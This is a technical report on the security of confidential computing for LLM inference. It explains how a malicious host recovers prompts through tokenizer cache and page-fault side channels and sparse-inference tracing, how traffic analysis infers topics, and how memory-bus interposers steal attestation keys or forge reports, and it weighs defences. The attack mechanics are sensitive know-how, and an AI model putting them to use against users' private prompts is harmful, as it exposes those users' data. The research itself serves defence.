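Memory encryption doesn't hide which addresses the processor accesses or when. If the addresses a program accesses depend on a secret, anyone who sees those addresses can infer the secret.

Researchers demonstrated this attack in 2015 against Intel's older SGX. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, an essay from the blockchain company Flashbots, repeats one of their examples. A program shows one welcome message to men and another to women, and the code for each message is on its own page of memory. Whoever controls the operating system can infer the user's sex from which page the program uses, without reading any data.

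The host can watch a confidential VM in a similar way because it still manages the VM's memory. On Intel machines, the host can have the TDX module temporarily block a page, which providers do to reclaim memory or move a VM to another server. If the guest tries to use a blocked page, the processor pauses the guest and reports the page to the host. The host can therefore block many pages, unblock each one when the guest tries to use it, and record the order in which the guest used them.

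The host and guest also share the processor's caches, which hold data in lines of 64 bytes. A host that tries to read a guest's private memory gets only filler, but the read takes longer if the guest has recently used that line. Reading an untouched line takes about 350 clock cycles. On the newest processor that the team tested, the host's read took over 150 cycles more if the guest had read the line, and longer still if the guest had written to it.

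### How TDXRay works

Hornetz and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, assume that the attacker controls the hypervisor and can use every function that TDX offers to a host. The attacker has no physical access and no accomplice inside the guest. The team found four signals that such a host can use:

| Signal | What the host observes | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | Which blocked page the guest asks for | 4-kilobyte page |
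| Load+Probe | How long a read of the guest's memory takes | 64-byte line |
| TSX-Probe | Whether such a read makes a hardware transaction fail | 64-byte line |
| MWAIT-Probe | When the guest uses a line that a sleeping processor core is waiting for | 64-byte line |

Google's reviewers warned in 2023 that several of these routes might leak, but had no TDX hardware to test on. The new work showed that those routes leak on three generations of Intel's Xeon server processors.

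TDXRay combines page blocking with one of the cache signals. Blocking pauses the guest soon after it uses an interesting page, and the host then uses the cache signal to find which lines of that page the guest used. The host takes this measurement on the same core the guest was using, so disabling hyperthreading, the precaution against StackWarp, doesn't prevent it.

AMD customers have less evidence about their risk. The four signals rely on features specific to Intel's processors, and the team didn't test AMD's. But a hypervisor on an AMD processor can also track which pages a guest uses. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) cites a finding by Gast and colleagues that SEV-SNP exposes as many as 228 performance counters to the hypervisor, which can use them to infer what a guest is doing.

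### Why tokenization leaks

A tokenizer turns text into numbers by looking up fragments of it in a table. In llama.cpp, the inference program that the team attacked, a hash function assigns each fragment to a bucket. Each bucket holds a chain of entries, which the program follows until it finds the fragment or reaches the end.

Suppose that a model knows only five words, and that each table entry fills one cache line:

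- Bucket 1 contains "my" in line A, followed by "negative" in line B.
- Bucket 2 contains "test" in line C.
- Bucket 3 contains "is" in line D, followed by "positive" in line E.

A user types "my test is positive". The tokenizer then uses these lines:

| Word | Lines used, in order |
|---|---|
| my | A |
| test | C |
| is | D |
| positive | D, E |

After each lookup the program returns to a particular page of its memory, so the host can tell where one lookup ends and the next begins. The last line read in each lookup contains the matching word. From A, C, D and D–E, the host can infer "my test is positive", even though all five lines stay encrypted throughout. If the test had been negative, the last lookup would have read A–B.

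The method makes mistakes when a lookup fails. Suppose the user writes "tests", which isn't in the table, and the hash function assigns it to bucket 2. The program checks line C, finds "test" there and stops, but the host records "test" as a match. Real tokenizers look up many fragments that aren't in the table, so the host's list contains extra and incorrect pieces. But it also contains the text of the prompt in longer readable stretches, which another language model can pick out.

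To use this method, the host must know which word each address holds. The vocabularies of open models are public, and companies that fine-tune such a model usually keep its vocabulary. The host then finds the table in the guest's memory by sending its own prompts and watching which pages the guest uses. For Llama 3.2, this took about 4,000 prompts and six hours. The team describes a way to cut the number to roughly 120. The result remains valid until the inference program restarts.

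The cache signal matters because a page alone is too coarse. Llama 3.2's 128,256 entries occupy 2,175 pages, or about 59 entries per page. Knowing the exact cache line narrows these to very few candidates, and the bucket usually identifies the correct one.

### How much of a prompt the host recovers

The team tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The guest processed each question only once, so the host had a single trace per question. A small commercial model, GPT-5 nano, then extracted the prompt from the recovered fragments.

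In a second test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles with names, addresses and payment details. Here a detail counted as stolen only if it appeared exactly in the raw output, without help from another model.

| Result | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
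| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The similarity score compares the original prompt *P* with the recovered text *P′*:

similarity = 1 − d(*P*, *P′*) / max(|*P*|, |*P′*|)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and the bars denote length in characters. The score doesn't measure meaning. If the host had recovered "my test is negative" instead of "my test is positive", four of 19 characters would be wrong and the similarity would still be 79%. The share of perfect recoveries is therefore more informative than the average, and it exceeds half for both models.

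A user would hardly notice the attack, because tokenizing a question during it took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma.

The experiment was simpler than a commercial service, since the guest had one virtual processor and eight gigabytes of memory and ran a program written for the test. The accuracy figures also assume that the host has already located the table. A host that can't send prompts to the right VM would struggle with that step, although the host of a public chatbot could open an account to send prompts. Confidential GPUs wouldn't prevent the attack, because tokenization normally runs on the CPU.

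### Why a private machine doesn't stop TDXRay

In the attack that Hornetz and colleagues describe, the attacker is the host, according to Hurst. The attack uses page blocking and other privileges that an ordinary tenant doesn't have. It therefore doesn't match one of Kaiser's slides, which describes "a co-tenant on the same socket" watching the tokenizer.

A dedicated machine removes the other tenants but not the host, which is the attacker in TDXRay. Kaiser's claim that attacks on shared silicon have "no one to mount them" on such a machine is therefore wrong for this attack.

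Keeping other people's programs off the machine does help against some related attacks. Hornetz and colleagues mention one by Gao and colleagues, in which a spy program on the same machine recovers text by monitoring the cache.

The audit view's limits on staff access are more relevant to TDXRay. TDXRay ran its tracer as a module in the host's kernel, so the attack is much harder for a single employee if the provider stops staff from loading such modules.

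### Reading prompts from the model's calculations

Protecting the tokenizer is not enough if a later step uses memory addresses that depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked the model's calculations inside a TDX guest with 16 virtual processors. This result makes it less likely that TDXRay's use of a single processor reflects a basic limit on this kind of spying.

The attack targets an optimization called sparse inference. Many of a model's neurons output zero for a given token, so some inference programs save time by not loading those neurons' weights. The weights of one neuron typically fill two pages of memory. A host that watches either page can therefore tell whether the neuron was active.

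Each neuron gives the host one bit per token. In theory, 15 neurons could distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, enough for the smallest vocabulary in the study (32,000 tokens), but different tokens can produce the same pattern. The attacker therefore runs a copy of the model to rank the likely next tokens and picks the highest-ranked one that matches the observed pattern.

The team recovered both prompts and replies by watching 100 neurons in the first layer, with BLEU scores above 0.95 on all five models. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. The monitoring slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%. When the team watched fewer neurons, some errors looked plausible. In one prompt, for example, "19 April 1984" became "19 April 2001".

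Unlike TDXRay, SparSEEty doesn't require the host to send prompts. It does require a copy of the model's weights, although the attack still worked when the operator had fine-tuned a public model with a small private add-on. Its main limitation is that at least part of the sparse calculation must run on the CPU. Most large commercial services run their models on GPUs, so they are more exposed to TDXRay than to SparSEEty. Some systems split the work between GPU and CPU, leaving rarely active neurons to the CPU. In a simulation of that arrangement, the attacker still recovered the text perfectly for three of the five models.

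### Defences and what they cost

After TDXRay, Intel and AMD still hold that software developers have to deal with side channels. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a security notice from April, describes the attack as "architecturally permitted observation". AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), published in May, repeats the advice to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. This is hard to do in a tokenizer, which looks up secret text in a table.

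#### Hiding the lookups

A data-oblivious table makes all lookups appear identical from outside. Hornetz and colleagues tried an existing design, which made lookups 52 to 369 times slower. Each lookup still took only microseconds, so they considered the slowdown acceptable for short prompts.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, tested a similar design in a complete service. It made tokenization about 19 times slower, and users waited on average 3.1 times as long for the first token of a reply. The team then built a faster version, which works like this:

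1. The program stores the table in a secret random order, so the position of an entry reveals nothing about its content.
2. After reading an entry, the program keeps a copy in a small temporary store. It searches the whole of this store at every lookup.
3. If the entry is already there, the program reads an unused dummy position from the main table. The host sees one new position either way.
4. After a fixed number of lookups, the program has to shuffle the table again, which is slow.

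A tokenizer's table never changes, so OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and use one while it reshuffles another. It also splits long prompts into parts, and the CPU tokenizes one part while the GPU works on the previous one.

In tests on a TDX guest with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, a system with OTRO took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as an unprotected one to produce the first token from 2,000-word prompts on three of the four models. With 100,000-word prompts, the first token arrived 2% to 4% sooner on those models. The gain must come from overlapping the work, because hiding the lookups adds work. On the fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, the GPU worked so fast that the reshuffling couldn't keep up, and the first token still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even with long prompts. OTRO also needs 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory for the tokenizer.

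Moving the tokenizer to the GPU would hide its memory accesses from the host, but it made tokenization about 632 times slower.

OTRO doesn't hide the length of a prompt. In a test with 20,000 known prompts, length alone narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about 47 equally likely candidates. Length helps an attacker who already has a list of possible prompts, such as standard forms, but reveals much less about a freely written message.

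#### Tokenizing on the user's device

The user's phone or laptop could tokenize the prompt and send encrypted token numbers to the confidential VM. The server would then have no text to tokenize, so the host could not use TDXRay to read the prompt. Hornetz and colleagues don't test this option, but it follows from their explanation of the leak.

The main drawback is compatibility. Every device needs the correct vocabulary for the model, and the operator has to update it whenever the model changes. The device would also have to turn the reply's numbers back into text. That step uses a similar table, so Hornetz and colleagues expect it to leak too, although they haven't tried the attack. If the server converts the prompt back into text, for example to run a safety filter, it recreates the problem. This option also doesn't help against SparSEEty, which targets a later stage.

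#### Changing the hardware

Hornetz and colleagues propose letting a guest forbid the host from blocking certain pages, though the provider would lose some freedom to move VMs or reclaim their memory. For the cache signals, they suggest that the processor keep the host's and guest's versions of a line separate, or treat every attempt by the host to read private memory as a cache miss. The cache changes require new processor designs, and the team hasn't tested any of the proposals.

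*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* suggests notifying the guest whenever the host interrupts it. The guest could then stop working if the interruptions became suspicious. Intel added a comparable feature to SGX in 2023. Customers can't add these notifications to TDX themselves, because the hardware accepts only a TDX module that Intel has signed.

A guest can already monitor its own performance for signs of an attack, such as an unusual number of cache misses. But a slowdown of 4% to 7%, as in SparSEEty, may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation on a busy server.

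Lee and colleagues showed that careful programming can protect a tokenizer with tolerable overhead, which supports the hardware view. An operator still has to apply the same care to every other step that handles prompts on the CPU.

### What encrypted network traffic reveals

The host can see the size and timing of a confidential VM's messages. So can an internet provider, a government that monitors the network, or someone on the same café Wi-Fi as the user, all without access to the server.

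TLS encrypts each piece of a streamed reply but preserves differences in length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The constant C is the same for each piece, so a packet containing "Unfortunately" is 11 bytes longer than one containing "No". A sequence of such differences can reveal a lot about the reply. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that if a packet contains several tokens, an observer learns only their combined length. Its attack reconstructs prompts and replies by matching observed traffic to text collected in advance.

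#### Recognizing a topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried to detect one sensitive topic among ordinary conversations. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings.

For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% only if the classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84% and Amazon's Nova models 71% to 78%, possibly because those services send more tokens together.

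The researchers also projected that, for 17 models, if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could plausibly have a true false-alarm rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, the observer would get about two false alarms for every real target conversation, whether or not it detected that conversation.

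#### Recognizing a model or task

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested several kinds of inference on 60,000 conversations and a separate set of tasks carried out by teams of AI agents. Random guessing would score 10% for the models and agent tasks, and about 17% for the prompt categories:

| What the observer tries to identify | Number of options | Accuracy |
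|---|---|---|
| Model that produced the reply | 10 | 97.7% |
| Category of prompt, such as coding or summarization | 6 | 76.7% |
| Task of a team of AI agents | 10 | Up to 90.7% |

The observer could still recognize agents' tasks from the traffic of a single agent in the team. But the models ran on the researchers' own server, and the observer knew the possible answers in advance. The prompt test also used only ten prompts per category, each repeated many times. Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts over the public internet could be considerably lower.

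#### Disguising the traffic

An operator can make traffic less revealing by adding random padding, sending several tokens together or inserting fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each method weakened their attack but none stopped it completely. Padding and fake packets use more bandwidth, and grouping tokens makes replies appear less smoothly. Some providers added initial countermeasures after the researchers contacted them.

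Confidential computing doesn't add any of these protections automatically. The operator has to build them into the program that sends the reply. Padding must be added inside the confidential VM before encryption, so that the host can't tell the padding from real text.

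## Does the protection extend to the GPUs?

The encryption built into AMD's and Intel's processors doesn't cover GPU memory, but NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. Researchers who examined this mode on a single GPU found that the host can see some metadata, but they didn't recover prompts or weights. With several GPUs, the protection depends on the hardware generation, and the operator has to encrypt traffic between servers.

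### How confidential mode works

A GPU needs prompts and weights as plain text in its own memory. They reach it over PCIe, a connection that the host can monitor. NVIDIA has published only outlines of its solution. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the details at IBM Research and Ohio State University, using an H100 GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The process has five steps:

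1. Secure boot: small security processors inside the GPU start one after another, and run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the confidential VM delivers some of this firmware through memory that the host can alter, but an altered copy fails the signature check.
2. Key agreement: the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Commands, data going to the GPU and data coming back all have different keys. A counter that changes with every message stops the host from replaying old data.
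3. Protected memory: the GPU turns most of its memory into a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from reading or writing it.
4. Attestation: software in the VM checks the GPU's signed report, including up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings, against values that NVIDIA publishes. The user can then declare the GPU ready for work.
5. Encrypted transfers: the GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results return the same way.

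To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read all of the GPU's control registers from outside, about 4.2 million positions. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions returned values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the exposed ones matter.

The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, so the protected region depends on the firewall. It is unclear whether the next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) say in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it does, but they had no Blackwell GPU to test. Yin and Wang (2026) say in *The Serialized Bridge* that it doesn't, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. Encryption would matter mainly against an attacker who can probe the memory inside the GPU's package, an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

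### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

The confidential VM holds the session keys, runs the driver that controls the GPU, and has the prompts and weights in its memory before they go to the GPU. A host that takes over the VM can therefore use the driver to copy the GPU's memory back and decrypt it, without attacking the GPU itself.

Attacks such as Heckler, Fabricked and BreakFAST thus also endanger data on the GPU. Gu and colleagues used a machine with AMD Zen 4 processors, which BreakFAST can break into if the firmware is old. The VM also checks the GPU's attestation report, so an attacker inside the VM could make it accept a forged one.

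### What the IBM and Ohio State study found

Gu and colleagues added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and to the encryption library that its closed software uses. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a malicious host would. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but its confidential mode didn't support more than one GPU in a VM, so they tested one GPU at a time.

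They identified six paths between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | Protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypts the content | Queue headers are plain text, and the host can change them |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Encrypts the content | Timing separates large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of GPU memory errors | Encrypts the content | The host can see when a report arrives |
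| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | Encrypts most commands or keeps them inside the GPU | The host can read and change the queue that sets up the path, though the GPU checks signatures on its commands |
| Erasing of freed GPU memory | Signs the commands | The host can read the commands and tamper with the signal that erasing has finished |
| CUDA, which carries weights, prompts and the GPU's programs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

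The command queue has the most serious confirmed weakness. The driver keeps a table of the queue's memory addresses in shared memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so a host can find it by searching for a page that begins with that page's address. The host can then change the markers that show which command comes next, and so might repeat, reorder or skip commands. Gu and colleagues didn't turn this into an attack that changes a model's output or exposes its data.

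CUDA is the most important path for an LLM, but the study provides the least evidence about it. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys but couldn't follow everything it did with them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) fill part of this gap in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU and counted the calls to the decryption function, which processed 8.44 gibibytes. The bulk of the data was therefore encrypted in transit, though the count can't show whether every small item was.

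Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't mention a reply. Newer NVIDIA drivers use a separate key to sign the commands that erase memory. The paper doesn't say whether their report prompted this change.

### Models that need several GPUs

GPUs that share a large model constantly exchange intermediate results. Within a server they use NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, often through switches called NVSwitches. Whether this traffic is encrypted depends on the generation:

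| Traffic | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between GPUs over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between servers | Only if the operator adds encryption | Only if the operator adds encryption |
| KV cache sent to another server | Only if the operator adds encryption | Only if the operator adds encryption |

On Hopper, a setting called Protected PCIe gives one customer all the connected GPUs in a server. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. According to an NVIDIA presentation that Gu and colleagues cite, the company left it unencrypted for speed. An attacker who can tap the links or switches could read or alter that traffic.

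Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and no longer requires one customer to take the whole server. Yin and Wang ran confidential VMs on a B300 server with eight GPUs, which the host can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight. Two GPUs in one VM exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and separate tenants could run at the same time.

The host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs. A customer can check the GPUs' confidential mode and the reported health of their connections, but attestation doesn't cover the switch-management software or its routing tables, so the customer can't verify that the host has configured the switches correctly. Yin and Wang consider this an unsolved problem for production services. NVLink encryption should still keep a misrouted message unreadable.

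The Blackwell tests covered servers with at most eight GPUs. They don't show whether the protection holds on next-generation Rubin GPUs or across the newest racks, where NVLink connects GPUs in different servers.

#### Traffic between servers

GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through RDMA, which lets a network card read and write memory without involving the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues report that confidential H100 machines in the cloud didn't support RDMA. Data had to pass through the CPU, which limited transfers to about 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 on ordinary machines. The operator also had to encrypt the network traffic, for example with IPsec, which can add up to 90% overhead.

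Some services run prefill and decoding on different machines. The prefill machine then has to send the KV cache, which is as sensitive as the prompt, to the decoding machine. GPU confidential mode protects the cache on its way from the GPU to the VM, but not on the network between the two machines.

A 30-gigabyte cache would take 10 seconds to send at 3 gigabytes per second and less than one second at 40, not counting any time added by network encryption. An operator can avoid the network by running both phases in one server. On Blackwell, the cache can then travel over encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid expect transfers between servers to remain difficult in confidential mode, but didn't measure them.

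### Leaks between tenants on shared hardware

Encryption doesn't hide how busy a shared component is. Three studies used this to spy on another tenant's GPU work, and none of them shows an attack on a GPU in confidential mode:

| Attack | What the tenants shared | What the spy learned | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAGE404 | One GPU, divided into slices | Which model was running and roughly how many tokens it processed | Not tested; tenants were containers with a common driver |
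| Cross-GPU timing channel | A server's memory controller | Length of replies and sometimes whether the model refused | Not tested |
| NVBleed | NVLink connections | Patterns of communication between GPUs | Not mentioned in the paper's abstract |

#### PAGE404

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) showed a leak on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. After the GPU reads from a region of CPU memory 256 times, a hardware counter prompts the driver to move the page in use to GPU memory. Tenants share these counters and the driver even if each has its own slice of the GPU under NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature.

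The spy repeatedly triggers such moves for its own pages and measures the delay. A longer delay shows that the other tenant is keeping the driver busy, and each model produces a characteristic pattern of delays. The spy was up to 94% accurate at identifying which of 20 models was running. Accuracy fell to 72% when the team trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's.

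The spy also estimated the number of tokens in a request with an average error of 4.6 tokens. But this test used only 20 prompts on one small model that handled one request at a time, and the spy didn't recover any text.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. They replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. They are right about the mechanism, since the leak comes from the counters and the driver.

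In confidential mode, each VM has its own driver, which should remove that part of the leak. Chrapek and colleagues also noted in 2025 that NVIDIA's confidential mode didn't support MIG. A confidential service at that time therefore couldn't have run in the setup that PAGE404 attacks.

#### The cross-GPU timing channel

A month later, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that tenants with separate GPUs can leak information too. When the victim's GPU writes to the server's main memory, it slows other traffic through the same memory controller. The spy's GPU measures how long reads from its own memory take, and the slowdown shows how long the victim's model spent generating a reply.

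The estimated reply lengths had a rank correlation of up to 0.99 with the true ones, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The 0.99 came from tests in which the researchers set the lengths and the spy could tell where each reply began and ended, which it could do in six of nine runs on the larger models. When the model chose when to end its replies, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

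The attack could sometimes detect refusals, because a refusal is often shorter than an answer. It was right about 95% of the time on one small model, but did no better than chance on Llama 3.1 8B. With Mistral 7B there was no signal to detect, because the model answered most of the forbidden questions at full length.

The attack needs a victim that writes to main memory almost continuously, for example because its model doesn't fit on the GPU. A standard vLLM server that moved its KV cache to main memory in short bursts didn't leak. Transfers through a temporary buffer gave no signal either, which suggests that confidential mode's staging buffers might weaken the attack, though Song and colleagues didn't test that.

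Placing the tenants on different memory controllers almost eliminated the signal, cutting the delay that the victim's activity added to the spy's reads from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3.

#### NVBleed

*NVBleed* (2025) describes two kinds of leak on NVLink. An attacker can time its own transfers to detect other traffic, or read performance counters that reveal too much. The paper demonstrates five attacks, one of them between virtual machines. Encrypting NVLink hides the content of messages but doesn't by itself prevent the delays the timing attack measures. This matters for Blackwell servers, where several confidential tenants can share the same switches.

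These results support the separation view more strongly than TDXRay does, because the attacker is another tenant rather than the host. A customer who rents the whole server, as many operators of large models do, prevents all three attacks, but this doesn't separate the operator's own users from one another inside the inference engine.

### What confidential mode costs

Measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%:

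| Measured by | GPU | Models | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 26–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Several, up to 397 billion parameters | 1–3% after tuning; 30–40% with standard software |

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 35.0% to 62.8%. Its figures for the delay between tokens suggest that these percentages are how much faster the ordinary system was than the protected one. Assuming so, the table converts them to a loss of speed for comparison with the other studies.

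The Blackwell figures come from companies that work on confidential computing. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, so their results are better evidence of large effects than of exact percentages. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main measurements five times.

Most of the performance loss on a single GPU comes from communication with the CPU, not from the GPU's calculations. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study of Hopper GPUs, by Zhu and colleagues, that also identified data transfer between CPU and GPU as an important source of overhead.

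#### Why small models and short requests pay more

Much of the communication cost is fixed. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to a B200 took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, an increase of about 12. The relative slowdown is roughly:

slowdown = *n* × *c* / *T*

Here *n* is the number of commands and small transfers in a step, *c* is the extra time for each, and *T* is the step's normal duration. Suppose a step needs 100 commands, which adds 1.2 milliseconds. This makes the step 40% slower for a small model that normally takes 3 milliseconds, but 4% slower for a large model that takes 30 milliseconds.

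A longer prompt also gives the GPU more work per command. In the H200 tests by Schambach and colleagues, the protection lengthened the wait for the first token by 11.2% to 38.3%, and this overhead shrank as prompts grew from 32 to 1,024 tokens. Processing many requests together helps for the same reason.

Faster GPUs lose proportionally more because *T* shrinks while *c* stays about the same. Yin and Wang found that the same inference software lost about 10% on a workstation-class Blackwell GPU and about 26% on the much faster B300.

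Models spread over several GPUs have an additional performance loss, which grows with the amount of encrypted NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% for a model on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The loss is larger for requests with long prompts and short replies, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data during prefill.

#### Reducing the cost

Software can avoid much of the slowdown by sending fewer commands. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs combine many commands into one. In a test by Asad and Grunseid with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph and 4% longer with one.

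Some optimizations for ordinary GPUs slow them down in confidential mode. vLLM normally prepares the next step while it copies the results of the last one from the GPU. On the B300, this overlap saved about 3 milliseconds per step in ordinary mode but added about 4 in confidential mode, where the transfers have to run one at a time. Turning off the overlap recovered 57% of the lost speed. Yin and Wang also wrote a loader that cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

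A more fundamental remedy is trusted I/O, which lets an approved GPU read a VM's private memory directly and encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. It would remove the staging buffer and much of the software that now selects what to encrypt. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers, according to the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Trusted I/O would also make the VM's security depend more on the GPU, because a compromised GPU could read the private memory that the VM shares with it.

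## Does attestation prove where the model runs?

Attestation doesn't prove where a model runs. A signed report identifies the processor and the software it measured, but doesn't contain the machine's location. A customer who is about to send a prompt depends on three claims:

- The hardware is genuine, so a real AMD or Intel processor enforces the protections.
- The software is the version the customer expects.
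- The customer's connection ends in that machine and not in another one.

Any one of the three claims can be false while the other two are true. Fabricked forged the measurement with software on AMD machines that lacked a patch, but several of the attacks below work on fully patched machines.

### Stealing a signing key from the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed a way to steal the key behind Intel's attestation reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes a small circuit board, called an interposer, that sits between a server and one of its DDR5 memory modules. An earlier attack of this kind needed equipment worth about $170,000. The new setup cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, and the team assembled the board with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

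The board records only encrypted data. But nothing in Intel's encryption changes from one write to the next (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026), so, like AMD's, it always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer who knows which ciphertext belongs to which value can therefore recognize that value when it appears at that address again.

The team targeted a protected Intel program that certifies the machine's attestation keys. To sign, it chooses a secret random number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching a precomputed value from a small table for each group of bits. With groups of two bits, the table would have four entries, numbered 0 to 3. If the attacker recognizes the ciphertexts of entries 3, 1 and 2, in that order, *k* begins with the bits 11 01 10.

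The program uses each *k* only once, but anyone who learns it can calculate the permanent signing key *d* from a single signature:

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. The team needed to observe only one signing operation. Intel's scheme rated the machine "UpToDate", so a key service that requires current firmware would have accepted its reports.

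The attacker also has to control the host's operating system. The board monitors only one of 16 memory channels, so the team changed the kernel to place the relevant data on that channel and forced the processor to fetch it from memory instead of its cache. A cloud provider, or an intruder who has taken over the host, already has this control.

#### Why one stolen key affects other machines

With the stolen key, an attacker can sign a report for any software on any computer, even one without confidential computing. The signature still leads back to Intel's root certificate. Opening one server therefore endangers customers whose data never reaches it, because the attacker can pose as a protected machine and request secrets from those customers' key services.

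A provider can also use a single compromised server more directly. It decides where each job runs, so it can send a chosen customer's job to that server, as deeglaze points out in *Move fast, make shit*.

The result on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. In an LLM service, such a key could let an attacker impersonate that VM to its users, but not forge attestation reports for other machines. Sakurai notes that Intel's machines, by contrast, keep attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

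### A growing family of cheap attacks

TEE.fail followed several other attacks on server memory. In 2024, BadRAM altered the data that specifies a memory module's size, so that two addresses led to the same memory cells. AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicates at startup. Battering RAM avoids startup checks because its board behaves normally while the machine boots and starts redirecting addresses afterwards (Keysight, 2025).

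| Attack | Cost of parts | Memory | What the board does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Forged SGX reports |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | SGX memory in plain text; forged SEV-SNP reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Forged SGX and TDX reports; keys from SEV-SNP guests |
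| DDRop | $159 | DDR5 | Drops selected writes | Forged TDX reports; debug access to TDX guests |

The DDRop figure excludes labour and assumes a batch of ten. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, earlier DDR5 boards had to slow the memory, which made them easier to notice. Theirs works at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest in software.

DDRop forges an attestation report without stealing a key. The attacker starts a confidential VM with a backdoor and uses the dropped writes to access the VM's control data. The attacker then replaces the VM's measurement with that of a legitimate program, and Intel's TDX module signs the result. Intel's optional memory checksums stop one VM from tampering with another's data, but they don't prevent this forgery because the attacker changes data under their own VM's key.

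#### The chip makers' replies

Intel considers physical attacks of this type out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

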